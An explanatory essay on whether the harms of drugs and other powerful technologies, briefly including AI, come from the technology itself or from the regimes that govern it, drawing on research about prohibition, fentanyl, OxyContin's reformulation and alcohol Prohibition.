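# Do the harms of powerful technologies come from the technology or from the rules that govern it?

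## The argument and where it came from

The harm associated with a technology depends on what the technology does and on the rules for making, selling and using it. Critics of bans argue that the rules cause much of the harm that the public blames on the technology. This argument developed in the debate over illegal drugs, and versions of it now appear in debates about other technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI).

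An overdose shows why the harm done by a technology is hard to separate from the harm done by the rules that govern it. A man buys what looks like a pharmacy painkiller from a dealer, swallows it and stops breathing. The tablet contains fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that kills in very small amounts. In *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, the policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins (2025) describes counterfeit pills of this kind, with about 2 milligrams of fentanyl in a tablet of 100 or 120 milligrams. If careless mixing adds one more milligram, the dose rises by half, and the buyer has no way to tell. A pharmacologist can fairly say that fentanyl killed him, and a critic of the drug laws can fairly say that he died because the law leaves the trade to people who don't label the dose. He would have lived without the drug, and probably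 also if the dose had been certain.

Blaming the law means comparing it with another law, and whether the law is to blame depends on which one is chosen. A shop that sold labelled fentanyl to any adult might have saved this man and killed others. A clinic that supplied only people who were already addicted would have helped him if he was one of them. A ban enforced well enough to leave the dealer with nothing to sell would also have kept the man alive, at least that day. "Regime harm" therefore means harm that would be smaller or absent if the same technology existed under a specified different regime.

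### Regimes, bans and illegal markets

A regime is the whole set of laws, enforcement, market rules and private policies under which people make and use a technology. Having few rules is also a regime. For most of the nineteenth century, Americans could buy opium, morphine and cocaine cheaply and without a prescription from drugstores, from grocers and by post (Ostrowski, *Thinking about Drug Legalization*, 1989). James Ostrowski, then an associate policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks that arrangement worked well, partly because nobody organised against opiates as the temperance societies did against drink. But the lack of a campaign is weak evidence that the drugs did no harm. Whether or not he is right, being able to buy the drugs so easily helped determine who took them and how much they took, just as a ban would have done.

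Prohibition is a rule that makes it an offence for nearly everyone to supply, possess or use something. Some buyers may be exempt. An American hospital, for example, may legally buy cocaine from a pharmaceutical company to use as an anaesthetic in surgery. A prohibition may also cover only some activities. Caulkins points out that Singapore's ban on chewing gum covers making, importing and selling it, but not chewing it.

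Decriminalisation removes or reduces the penalties for users while supply stays illegal. Legalisation permits supply as well, usually with regulation. Decriminalisation would spare the man with the tablet an arrest, but he would still get the same unlabelled pill from the same dealer, so it is misleading to treat it as a step towards legalisation, as people often do. The Cato Institute's *Just Say Nudge* makes the related point that many of the major costs of illicit drugs arise in their manufacture and sale. Legalisation can take very different forms. A state can let people grow cannabis for themselves, license non-profit clubs, run the shops itself or hand the trade to companies that earn more when customers consume more. The Netherlands has long tolerated the retail sale of cannabis in coffee shops while still enforcing its laws against the growers and wholesalers who supply them.

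An illegal market is trade between willing buyers and sellers in which the law can punish at least one side for taking part. This definition excludes fraud and coercion. Because both sides are willing, neither has a reason to call the police, which is much of the reason enforcement is difficult. Some bans produce enormous illegal markets, and others produce almost none.

### From the Harrison Act to the economists

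The complaint that a drug law does more harm than the drug is nearly as old as American drug law. The Harrison Act of 1914 appeared to regulate the orderly sale of opiates, but courts later read it as a prohibition. A 1926 editorial in the *Illinois Medical Journal*, which Ostrowski reprints in part, complained that the act had doubled dealers' revenue and made things difficult for honest doctors. In 1972 the economist Milton Friedman called for legalizing heroin on ethical and economic grounds.

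Richard Cowan, a campaigner for legal cannabis, took the argument further in the magazine *National Review* in December 1986. The 1926 editorial had said that the ban enriched criminals and failed to stop the trade. Cowan also blamed prohibition for the drugs themselves, claiming that it had created crack cocaine. He proposed an "Iron Law of Prohibition", which links tougher enforcement to more potent drugs. The economist Mark Thornton repeated it in the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* (1991). Caulkins considers the word "law" an overstatement. Still, Cowan's argument changed the debate, because it let critics blame the law even for overdoses, the harm most directly tied to a drug's chemical effects.

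Ostrowski's own paper begins with an easier case. In March 1988, stray bullets from a dispute over drugs in the Bronx killed Vernia Brown, a 19-year-old mother who had no part in it. Unless the gunmen were intoxicated, the effects of taking drugs had nothing to do with her death, and Ostrowski calls it a direct consequence of the war on drugs. He offers legalisation as a cure for what he calls the "drug problem problem", meaning the crime, corruption and AIDS that come from fighting drug use with the criminal law, but he does not promise that it would end addiction.

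Jeffrey Miron, an economist at Harvard, built a research programme on this contrast. He argued in *The Economics of Drug Prohibition and Drug Legalization* (2001) that many harms people attribute to drug use come from prohibition. The subtitle of his book chapter *The Economics of Illicit Drugs* (2004) contrasts harm from prohibition with harm from drugs. *Government Policy Toward Illegal Drugs* (2011) lists many harms from prohibition, including shootings between dealers who cannot sue each other, thefts by users who face high prices, overdoses and poisonings where nobody controls quality, HIV from shared needles, bribed officials, and violence in supplier countries such as Colombia and Afghanistan.

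Miron also proposes replacing the ban on drugs with a tax. Enforcing the ban raises traffickers' costs. If the tax were slightly lower than that added cost, and the same enforcement were directed at anyone who evaded it, sellers who paid the tax would have lower costs than sellers who hid, so the trade would move into the open. Because the price would barely change, Miron expects consumption to barely change too, while the harms of the underground market would mostly disappear. He says this would fail if demand responded very strongly to price, or if the ban itself put many people off drugs, but he thinks neither is true in practice. His opponents think the ban does put many people off drugs, and much of the disagreement is about that.

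In *Assessing alternative drug control regimes* (1996), Robert MacCoun, Peter Reuter and Thomas Schelling made the most systematic early attempt to sort the harms of drugs. They listed nearly 50 categories of harm and identified who mainly bears each one and what mainly causes it. *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (MacCoun and Martin, 2008) reports that others besides the user bore some of the harm in every category, which contradicts the idea that drug use is a victimless crime. It also reports that in more than half of the categories, the harm came mainly from the drug's illegal status or from enforcement of the law, at least under the American regime of the time.

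That finding counts kinds of harm, so lower house prices near a drug market make one entry, and a very large number of deaths would also make one. People can easily mistake it for a finding about "more than half of the harm". MacCoun and his co-authors insist that the total harm also depends on how many people use a drug and how much they take.

### Where the disagreement lies

Some people's views on drug policy don't depend on this sorting. To identify those who object to intoxication itself, MacCoun and Reuter imagined a drug called Rhapsodol. It gives half an hour of beautiful imagery and love for all living creatures, works only once a day and only on a person who sits or lies still, and has no aftereffects. Anyone who would still ban it objects to intoxication as such. At the other extreme, the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz held that the government has no right to interfere with what people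 swallow or inject, whatever the consequences. MacCoun and Martin think that few people hold either view purely on principle, since most who call drug use or drug bans immoral also cite consequences.

Among those who argue from consequences, Miron represents the view that most of the harm comes from the ban. The Independent Institute, which published his book *Drug War Crimes*, summarises his view in almost those words. The weak point is the word "most", because Miron shows many ways a ban can hurt people and readily grants that it may also reduce drug use, but listing these effects is not enough to establish how they compare in size.

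The political scientist James Q. Wilson held that the greater danger lies in the substance. In *Against the Legalization of Drugs*, Wilson (1990) expected legalisation to sharply increase the use of cocaine, heroin and PCP, with more accidents and violence. He thought legalising heroin would have removed the financial and medical reasons to avoid it. An article in the magazine American Heritage cites the treatment specialist Herbert Kleber's estimate that between 12 and 55 million Americans would be addicted if cocaine and heroin were legally available. The width of that range shows how uncertain the estimate is. Older British figures are more informative. Thomas Bewley found that heroin addicts in Britain in 1968 died at 28 times the rate of other people their age, although clinics there offered free or cheap heroin and clean needles. People who become addicted also differ from their neighbours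 in other ways, and some no doubt bought on the street. Heroin therefore does not account for the whole gap, but the death rate was still high enough to show that a clean, legal supply did not make addiction safe.

Even a ranking that tries to measure only the harms of the drug itself can reflect the rules that govern it. David Nutt and colleagues rated drugs by their "intrinsic" harms in the *Lancet* in 2007. MacCoun and Martin give the worst five as heroin, cocaine, barbiturates, street methadone and alcohol, and one of these, street methadone, is defined by where people buy it.

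MacCoun and Reuter's book *Drug War Heresies* (2001) traces many harms to prohibition but does not endorse legalisation. Miron, who reviewed it for the Independent Institute, sets out their reasons: legal supply would raise drug use substantially, the increase would be bad, a milder ban of the European sort would bring most of the benefits of legalisation anyway, and the outcome is uncertain. He questioned why a ban mild enough to cause only mild side effects would hold down consumption so strongly. MacCoun and Reuter's answer was that legal companies advertise and sell the product everywhere, which dealers cannot do even where the police are lax. Miron doubted that advertising would add much to overall use. Sports betting in the United States gives some support to their view, though betting differs from heroin. Caulkins notes that legal firms replaced the trip to a casino or racetrack with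 a phone app open at all hours.

Reuter later put numbers on this uncertainty in *Is Prevalence an Appropriate Target for Drug Policy?*. He expects legalisation to massively cut the average harm of each episode of use and to raise the number of users, but he sees no way to tell whether the rise would be 50% or 500%, so total harm could rise or fall. The harm would also fall on different people. Poor urban neighbourhoods would be rid of the violence and disorder of the drug markets, while middle-class parents like Reuter would have more reason to worry that a son might try cocaine. He is comfortable with that exchange and admits that this is easy for him to say.

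When the totals are this uncertain, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Ostrowski places it on the defenders of prohibition, who must show that use would rise substantially without the ban and that the extra harm would outweigh all the harm the ban now causes. Reuter observes that in practice the advocates of change bear it, "for better or for worse". Two people can therefore accept the same evidence about fentanyl and still disagree about the law because they place the burden of proof on different sides.

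The late drug-policy scholar Mark Kleiman had a dictum for the position in between, which Caulkins reports: a society choosing between prohibition and legalisation can choose the type of drug problem it has, but it cannot choose to have none. One of those problems could still be ten times the size of the other, so a person who accepts the dictum still has to measure them, drug by drug and rule by rule.

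### When the regime is the economic order

Libertarians in the drug debate are not alone in blaming the regime. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used the same form of argument against markets. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, quoted in Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang talks about magic, AI, capitalism, and superheroes* (2021), he said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same holds for most fears of technology. Whereas Cowan and Miron blame a restriction, Chiang blames the ordinary, permissive commercial rules under which companies build and deploy machines.

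Chiang's version is harder to test. Miron can describe his alternative in detail, including the tax, whereas Chiang's comparison requires the same technology in a different economy, and he concedes that technology and capitalism are so intertwined that they are hard to tell apart. His remark also depends on a judgement about the technology. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Klein had asked him whether people should fear a superintelligent AI that copies itself, and Chiang had already argued in the *New Yorker* that machines are unlikely to improve themselves without end. For someone who finds that prospect plausible, changing the economic system would not obviously remove the fear.

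### The same question about AI

Governments and companies both write the rules for AI. An export control is a government rule that requires permission before a good, software or service reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. Companies add their own restrictions, especially on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. One is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it, alter it and leave out any safeguards the developer added.

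The rules for AI are still being written, and proposals range from very few restrictions to a ban on building superintelligence. If the danger lies mainly in the systems themselves, even a ban with serious drawbacks may be worth having. But if much of the danger comes from the rules, either because restrictions are badly aimed or because companies race each other with few restrictions, a ban could deprive people of the benefits and leave much of the danger in place.

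## How to divide harm between a technology and its rules

Finding out how much of a danger comes from the rules requires a way to add up the harm. MacCoun and Reuter do this for drugs by multiplying three quantities:

total harm = number of users × doses per user × harm per dose

MacCoun and Martin define the last factor as the average harm one dose does to the user and to everyone else. They repeat the multiplication for each kind of harm and add the results.

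Harm per dose is the total harm divided by the number of doses, so the formula is true by definition and can't show by itself that a ban is good or bad. It is useful because a change in the law can raise one factor while lowering another, and people arguing about the law often look at only one. *Will drug use rise?* (Murkin, 2016), a report for a British charity that campaigns for legal regulation, finds that both sides do this. Reformers concentrate on harm per dose and are often reluctant to ask whether use could rise enough to cancel the gain. Defenders of prohibition, who concentrate on the number of users, rarely consider that a much safer dose might justify some increase in use.

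Mixing total harm with harm per user gives strange results. *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, 2011) identifies this error in a later ranking by Nutt's group, which measured harm to users per person but harm to others mainly across the whole society. Tobacco scored 26 and the sedative GHB 19, although Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. The number of smokers hardly affected the score because most of the harm from smoking falls on smokers.

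A ban also does harm that has little to do with how many doses people take. Marlatt (1996), in *Harm Reduction*, quotes a public health working group that wanted drug policy to reduce the harms of the "production, consumption, and control of drugs". Researchers often leave out the harms of control. According to Roberts, Bewley-Taylor and Trace (2006), in *Monitoring Drug Policy Outcomes*, economic models of drug misuse generally exclude the costs of policy, such as police and prosecution, and this makes them less useful for comparing policies. It therefore helps to give enforcement its own term:

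total harm = (number of users × doses per user × harm per dose) + harm of enforcement

The new term covers police budgets, time in prison and the damage a conviction does to a person's job prospects. Shootings between dealers belong in harm per dose because they come with the trade. Counting them in both places would make the ban look worse than it is. The two parts of the sum can change independently. Reuter argues, for instance, that the United States could halve the number of people it locks up for drug offences with essentially no change in how many people use drugs.

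### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers and covers only deaths among users. Suppose that under a ban, a million people each take 100 doses of a drug a year, and one dose in 10,000 kills. That makes 100 million doses and 10,000 deaths. Under legal sale, 3 million people each take 150 doses a year, but shops sell a labelled product of known strength, and only one dose in 100,000 kills. That makes 450 million doses and 4,500 deaths. The last column of the table shows a second ban, under which the drug is less dangerous than under the first but still more dangerous than the legal product.

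| | Ban | Legal sale | Ban with safer doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 3 million | 1 million |
| Doses per user | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Deaths per 100,000 doses | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Total deaths | 10,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 |

With the first set of numbers, legal sale prevents 5,500 deaths even though people take 4.5 times as many doses. If the ban makes each dose *r* times as deadly as a legal one, it causes 1,000 × *r* deaths, against 4,500 under legal sale. The two are equal when *r* is 4.5, the same as the ratio of doses. Leaving enforcement aside, the ban does more harm only if *r* is higher than that. In the first column *r* is 10, but in the last it is only 3, so the ban does less harm there.

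Of the 3,000 deaths in the last column, 2,000 would not have happened if the same people had taken the same number of legal doses. It would still be wrong to conclude that legal sale saves lives, because legal sale would bring more users and more doses.

Enforcement could reverse the result again. The ban in the last column saves 1,500 lives compared with legal sale, so it would lose that advantage if its arrests and prison sentences did additional harm as bad as 1,500 deaths. To make that comparison, someone has to decide how many years in prison are as bad as a death, which the formula doesn't settle.

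Whether a ban does more harm than legal sale can depend on how much legalisation would increase drug use. Reuter estimates that it might raise the number of users by 50% or by 500%. If each user took the same number of doses as before, the break-even point for how many times more dangerous a ban makes each dose would be 1.5 at the low estimate and 6 at the high one. A ban that tripled the danger of each dose would therefore do more harm than legal sale at the low estimate and less at the high one. Forecasts can vary widely even for one drug in one place. In *Comments on "Rethinking America's Illegal Drug Policy"*, MacCoun (2011) used estimates from four experts and himself to make twenty forecasts of how lower prices would affect demand for cannabis in California. Nineteen ranged from no change to a rise of 84%, and the other was a seventeen-fold increase.

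The example also treats the factors as if each could change alone, but the average harm per dose depends on who takes the doses. MacCoun and Martin point out that harm is concentrated among the small share of users who take very large amounts. This helps explain why harm from cocaine stayed high in the United States while the number of users fell. Legal sale might lower the average without making any dose safer if it mainly attracted occasional users, or raise it if it mainly turned occasional users into daily ones.

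Danger also deters people from using a drug. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson note that making a drug more harmful can, at least in theory, lower total harm if enough people avoid it as a result. Conversely, a cleaner supply could raise total harm by leading more people to use the drug. This gives some support to opponents of harm reduction who say it "sends the wrong message", though whether the effect is large enough to matter has to be determined for each drug.

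### Why shares of blame can exceed 100%

In the invented example, legal sale makes each dose safer and raises use, and deaths fall by 5,500, from 10,000 to 4,500. The number of lives saved by the safer doses depends on which change is counted first. If the doses become safer first, deaths fall to 1,000, a saving of 9,000 lives, and the increase in use then adds 3,500 deaths. If use rises first, deaths climb to 45,000, and the safer doses then save 40,500 lives. There is no basis in the example for choosing one order over the other, so there is no single correct figure for the lives saved by safer doses.

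Blame has the same problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technology does 100 units of harm under a ban, 40 under another regime and none if it does not exist. Removing the technology avoids 100 units, and changing the regime avoids 60. If we treat these figures as shares of the blame, the technology gets 100% and the ban gets 60%, or 160% in all. The total exceeds 100% because 60 of the units need both the technology and the ban. Removing either one prevents them, so both calculations count them.

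Epidemiologists often face this problem, because most diseases have several causes. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses Rothman's model, in which a "sufficient cause" is a set of conditions that together produce a case of disease, and each condition is a "component cause". If any one component is missing, the set doesn't produce the disease. For the man who died from the counterfeit painkiller, the components included the fentanyl, the unlabelled dose and his decision to swallow the drug. Removing any one of them would probably have saved him, so it makes no sense to attribute a third of his death to each.

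*On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) describes an imaginary group of 1,000 people, 35 of whom develop a disease. Smoking and asbestos together cause 21 of the cases, and smoking without asbestos causes another 9. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%. Removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71% (the paper prints 61%, apparently a slip). The percentages add up to 157%.

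The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a similar point about genes and environment in 1974. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to say how much of the wall each built. Some drug harms can be counted separately, like the bricks in the first wall. For example, a ban may cause one man's death by poisoning, while the drug damages another man's liver as it would under any law. Overdoses from unlabelled pills are like the second wall, because the drug and the missing label act together to cause them.

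Lewontin also warned that a measurement of how much each factor matters holds only for the population and conditions in which it was made. The harm a ban adds likewise depends on the conditions in which a government imposes it. Caulkins and colleagues note that alcohol prohibition brought gangland violence to the United States in the 1920s but does not do so in Saudi Arabia today. They also observe that bans on LSD and PCP are fairly easy to enforce because few people sell or use those drugs, whereas a new ban on alcohol would face tens of millions of drinkers. This fits Rothman and Greenland's principle that the strength of one component cause depends on how common the others are.

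Writers on drug policy often treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided between drugs and the law. Miron's review of *Drug War Heresies* for the Independent Institute praises the book for showing that many evils people attribute to drugs result "instead" from prohibition. "Instead" implies that any blame placed on the law must be taken off the drug. But the shooting that killed Vernia Brown depended on a drug that people would pay for, a ban that kept dealers out of the courts, and guns. Ostrowski had good reason to say that the drug war led to her death, but the guns and the demand for drugs also contributed.

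The same difficulty affects MacCoun and colleagues' finding that more than half of their categories of harm come mainly from illegality or enforcement. When a harm requires both the drug and the law, calling one of them the main source is partly a judgement about which is easier to change. If the law is easier to change, that may be a good reason to concentrate on it, but it does not show how much of the harm the law causes.

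It is better to ask what would change if a rule changed than to ask whether the technology or the rule is the real cause. Evidence can, at least in principle, answer the first question because it compares two situations, while the second may have no answer when both causes are necessary. Caulkins and colleagues write, "Users may choose between drugs, but societies choose between policies." They propose a table with at least two rows for each drug, one for its harms under the present law and one for its expected harms under a different law. Each kind of harm gets its own column, so overdoses and burglaries don't have to be combined into a single score.

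An ordinary ranking of drugs has only the first of those rows. In a Canadian ranking (Crepault, 2026), a panel gave alcohol a harm score of 79, tobacco 45 and nonprescription opioids 33. According to the study, these scores reflect current Canadian policy as well as pharmacology, so a ban on alcohol would not necessarily remove 79 points of harm, and opioids might not stay at 33 if shops sold them to any adult.

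In the example with 100 and 40 units, the improvement of 60 is a net figure. The new regime might prevent 75 units of the old harm and create 15 units of a different kind, perhaps for different people. The example also assigns zero harm to a world without the technology, which assumes that nobody turns to a harmful substitute. And some harms that accompany a technology may be caused by something else. MacCoun and Martin report evidence that drug use can lead to crime, that crime can lead to drug use, and that a person's circumstances can lead to both. In the last case, neither removing the drug nor changing the law would necessarily prevent the crime.

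### Technologies that seem to need a particular regime

Comparing regimes assumes that the technology could exist under either of them. The political theorist Langdon Winner questioned this in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" He argued that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power, or at least fit it much better than others. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which is so destructive that it has to be kept under a centralised, strictly hierarchical chain of command. He also discussed the environmentalist Denis Hayes's claim that relying safely on nuclear power as the main source of energy might be possible only in a totalitarian state, and that dispersed solar equipment was more compatible with freedom and equality.

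If Winner is right about a technology, some regime harm comes with having the technology. Suppose the technology that does 100 units of harm under a ban could not operate under the regime that would reduce the harm to 40. Then the 60 units could be avoided only by giving up the technology, not by changing the rules. So the right baseline is the least harmful regime under which the technology can operate. Someone deciding whether to have the technology should count all the harm that remains under that regime, and better rules can remove only the harm above that level.

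Comparing the same technology under different political systems is one way to test Winner's claim. France has drawn most of its electricity from nuclear reactors for decades and is still a democracy, so Hayes's prediction was wrong in its strong form. A weaker version is more plausible, since reactors need guards, checks on staff and some secrecy even in free countries. Nuclear weapons are closer to what Winner described. The United States, China and North Korea have very different political systems, but all reserve the decision to use these weapons for a few people at the top. But tight control over the weapons has not spread to the rest of political life in countries such as Britain and France.

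Drugs are weaker evidence that a technology can be governed in only one way. Nothing in the chemistry of opium requires a ban, and Americans once bought it by mail. Caulkins and colleagues note that small, primitive methamphetamine laboratories pollute their surroundings, and that this problem would disappear if the drug were legal. Someone who saw only those laboratories might easily blame the pollution on the drug itself rather than on the ban.

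However, chemistry makes some rules unworkable. Because crack is easy to make from powder cocaine, a law that allowed the powder and banned crack would still leave crack widely available. A drug as potent as fentanyl must be made precisely whoever sells it, so a legal trade without quality control would keep some of the danger of the illegal one. For drugs, then, Winner's argument is better at ruling out regimes than at proving that only one is possible.

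Claims that a technology leaves no choice also deserve some suspicion. Winner noticed that appeals to practical necessity tend to displace other moral and political arguments. People who run a technology, or who want to police it, may call their preferred rules necessary when those rules are only convenient for them.

### What the formula leaves out

The invented example counted only deaths among users. The formula can include harm to other people, but an estimate based on overdose records will miss harm to a child whose parent is addicted or a pedestrian hit by an intoxicated driver. Murkin notes that official figures may record the pedestrian's death as a traffic death, with no mention of the drug.

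A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. MacCoun and Martin report that African Americans use illicit drugs at about the same rate as European Americans, or sometimes a lower one, but suffer a disproportionate share of the arrests and of the violence around drug markets. Two regimes could produce the same total harm but treat these groups very differently. Reuter is willing to accept more risk for middle-class families in return for safer poor neighbourhoods, which is a judgement about fairness that comparing totals cannot settle.

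Even the total is hard to calculate, because it combines very different things. Roberts and colleagues ask how anyone should weigh overdose deaths against street robberies. A British government index did combine HIV infections, burglaries and many other harms into one figure. Economists more often convert the harms into money. One study put the cost of the most harmful illegal drugs in England and Wales in 2000 at between £10.1 billion and £17.4 billion. The range is wide because three methods of estimating the number of problem users gave results from 281,125 to 506,025. An American study that used standard public health guidelines left out the pain and suffering of dependent users and their families. Reuter doubts that anyone except an economist finds such totals persuasive, since calculating them would mean weighing more addiction against policing that is less intrusive and divisive.

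The formula also leaves out liberty and pleasure. It gives a harmless dose a value of zero, so preventing a million harmless doses appears to be no loss. Caulkins counts the loss of harmless use, and of the freedom to choose it, among the drawbacks of prohibition, and says that most people who try addictive drugs suffer no obvious harm. Caulkins and colleagues observe that alcohol is legal partly because of the pleasure it gives, while policy ignores the benefits that users find in other drugs.

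The formula is least useful for rare catastrophes. Average harm per use is informative when accidents happen often enough to count. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, the same as under the first ban in the invented example. But there is a 95% chance of no accident in 50 years, and anyone who estimated the danger from those years would put it at zero. A government that waited for deaths before changing the rules would act after the catastrophe. For dangers of this kind, including the catastrophes some people fear from advanced AI, estimates have to rest largely on how an accident could happen and whether different rules would make it less likely.

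## How a ban changes a drug market

Critics of prohibition say it makes each dose of a drug more dangerous. They argue that sellers move to stronger products, users who lose one drug turn to a worse one, and buyers lose the labels, courts and police that protect customers in a legal trade. Arrests and prison sentences do further harm. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

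### Stronger drugs

The economists Armen Alchian and William Allen pointed out that adding the same fixed cost to two versions of a product makes the better version relatively cheaper. For example, shipping a good apple costs as much as shipping a poor one, so buyers far from the orchard have more reason to choose the good one.

The same reasoning applies to smuggling. Suppose, with invented prices, that a gram of ordinary cannabis costs $5 in a legal market, and a gram with twice as much THC, the main intoxicating substance, costs $10. A ban then adds $20 to the cost of either gram, because a weak gram is as hard to hide as a strong one.

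| | Ordinary gram | Strong gram | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal sale | $5 | $10 | 2.0 |
| Ban that adds $20 per gram | $25 | $30 | 1.2 |
| Ban that multiplies prices by five | $25 | $50 | 2.0 |

Under the $20 ban, someone who wants the THC in one ordinary gram can pay $25 for that gram or $15 for half a gram of strong cannabis. Cowan's "Iron Law of Prohibition", "the harder the enforcement, the harder the drugs", relies on this effect.

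The result depends on what kind of cost the ban adds. In the last row of the table, dealers raise their prices in proportion to the value of the goods, as they might if they mainly worried about losing stock to the police or robbers. The strong gram still costs twice as much as the ordinary one, so buyers have no new reason to prefer it.

Caulkins accepts Cowan's logic and thinks it may fit alcohol especially well, since whiskey is easier to smuggle than beer. But he thinks ease of smuggling is only one influence on potency, and not necessarily the most important. Cannabis that American police seized before 2000 never contained more than 5% THC. Soon after legalisation, the labels on cannabis flower in state-licensed shops routinely showed more than 20%, and shops now also sell extracts with 60% or 90%.

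This comparison is imperfect because it sets police samples against shop labels, where sellers may exaggerate strength, and because growing methods improved over the same years. Even so, the gap is too wide to fit a general rule that bans make drugs stronger and legal sale makes them weaker. Companies that compete for customers can have reasons to sell stronger products. A government that licenses those companies can at least cap their products' strength, as Quebec does by banning cannabis products above 30% THC.

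A small package of fentanyl can replace a large shipment of heroin, which makes it look like a better case for Cowan, but fentanyl is also cheap to produce because it needs no poppy harvest. Its spread alone can't show how much each advantage mattered. Traffickers also smuggle many of the counterfeit pills described earlier across the border as finished pills, which are only about 2% fentanyl by weight, far weaker than typical fentanyl powder. Caulkins notes that heroin traffickers, too, dilute their product well before it reaches the country where they sell it. If saving space mattered most, traffickers would smuggle the pure drug and dilute it afterwards.

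### Users who switch to a worse drug

A restriction can also cause displacement, in which the restricted activity moves to another place, supplier or product. The best evidence comes from OxyContin, a prescription painkiller that stayed legal. Purdue Pharma's pill released the opioid oxycodone slowly over 12 hours, but people who crushed it could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue stopped shipping the old pill and replaced it with one that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the drug as directed could continue as before, but people who misused it lost a product of known strength.

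In surveys, OxyContin misuse fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little for a decade. Around 2010, among other changes, new prescription monitoring programmes were introduced and Florida cracked down on clinics that sold opioid prescriptions freely, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the new OxyContin pill was responsible.

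Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states to separate the effect of the new pill from these other changes. A state where many people misused OxyContin should feel the change more than a state where few did. In simplified form, their model was:

heroin death rate = state effect + year effect + (δ × earlier OxyContin misuse) + error

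The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country at once. The coefficient δ, estimated separately for each year, measures how much more the heroin death rate had changed since 2009 in states with more OxyContin misuse. Before 2010, δ was close to zero, so heroin deaths had followed similar paths in states with more and less misuse. After that, δ rose sharply and kept rising through 2013.

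By 2013, states had about 2.8 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each additional percentage point in their earlier rate of OxyContin misuse. The figure rose to 3.6 when the model also accounted for painkiller misuse in general, which suggests that the cause was specific to OxyContin. Leaving out Florida did not change the conclusion. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. That estimate is less certain than the difference between states because it extends a pattern across states to the whole country.

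In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested every month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as the possible turning point in heroin deaths. September 2010 fitted best, one month after the switch to the reformulated pill. Shipments of oxycodone stopped growing in the third quarter of 2010. If doctors had become more cautious about opioids in general, shipments of other opioids should have turned down too, but none of the seven others they checked showed a similar downturn.

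Heroin deaths rose fastest in states where both oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been high before the change, presumably because people there had an opioid habit and could easily find a heroin dealer. In a survey of people in treatment for OxyContin misuse, about a third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin.

The effect on total deaths is less certain. Alpert and colleagues found no net change in overdose deaths. Evans and colleagues write in their summary that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented, but their results show only that they could not rule out one-for-one replacement. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change in three of their four groups of states, but not in the group with high oxycodone use and an established heroin trade.

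Both studies cover only the first few years. In an article by the American Economic Association, Alpert cautioned that the new pill might still prevent some people from starting to misuse opioids. A restriction can fail people who are already addicted but still keep others from becoming addicted. The results also don't show that Purdue should have kept selling the old pill, since deaths from prescription opioids had nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. Neither study tests the option of changing the pill while offering OxyContin users easy access to methadone treatment.

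Producers can switch too. Alpert and colleagues cite research finding that controls on particular methamphetamine ingredients affected prices only briefly, because manufacturers turned to chemicals the law didn't cover.

### Doses of unknown strength

People who buy illegal opioids rarely know how strong they are. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of drugs sold as fentanyl in Los Angeles. Their purity ranged from less than 0.1% to 69.7%, with a median of 10%. Someone used to the median product could therefore take the usual amount from a new bag and get about seven times the usual dose.

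The same dose also affects people differently. Dasgupta and colleagues cite experiments in which it took 4.3 times the concentration of fentanyl to slow breathing as much in people with a tolerance to opioids as in newcomers. A label would let users adjust the dose to their own tolerance, though it would not remove the danger. A legal manufacturer has to put the same amount in every pill and can face a lawsuit if it doesn't. While the drug stays illegal, drug-checking services, which test samples that users bring in, can give users some of the information a label would.

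### Alcohol Prohibition and violence

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and both sides of the drug debate cite the result. Nobody kept sales records for the illegal trade, so historians and economists have to infer how much people drank. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals. They estimated that drinking first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to between 60% and 70%. Miron is a leading critic of drug prohibition, but even by his estimate Americans drank about a third less in the later years of the ban than before it.

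People also drank more dangerous alcohol during Prohibition. Federal rules required manufacturers to add poisons such as methanol to industrial alcohol so that nobody would drink it. Bootleggers stole it, tried to remove the poison and sometimes failed. Thornton's Cato paper gives a national toll from poisoned liquor of 1,064 deaths in 1920 and 4,154 in 1925. These deaths were a direct harm of the rules, since the rules put much of the poison in the alcohol.

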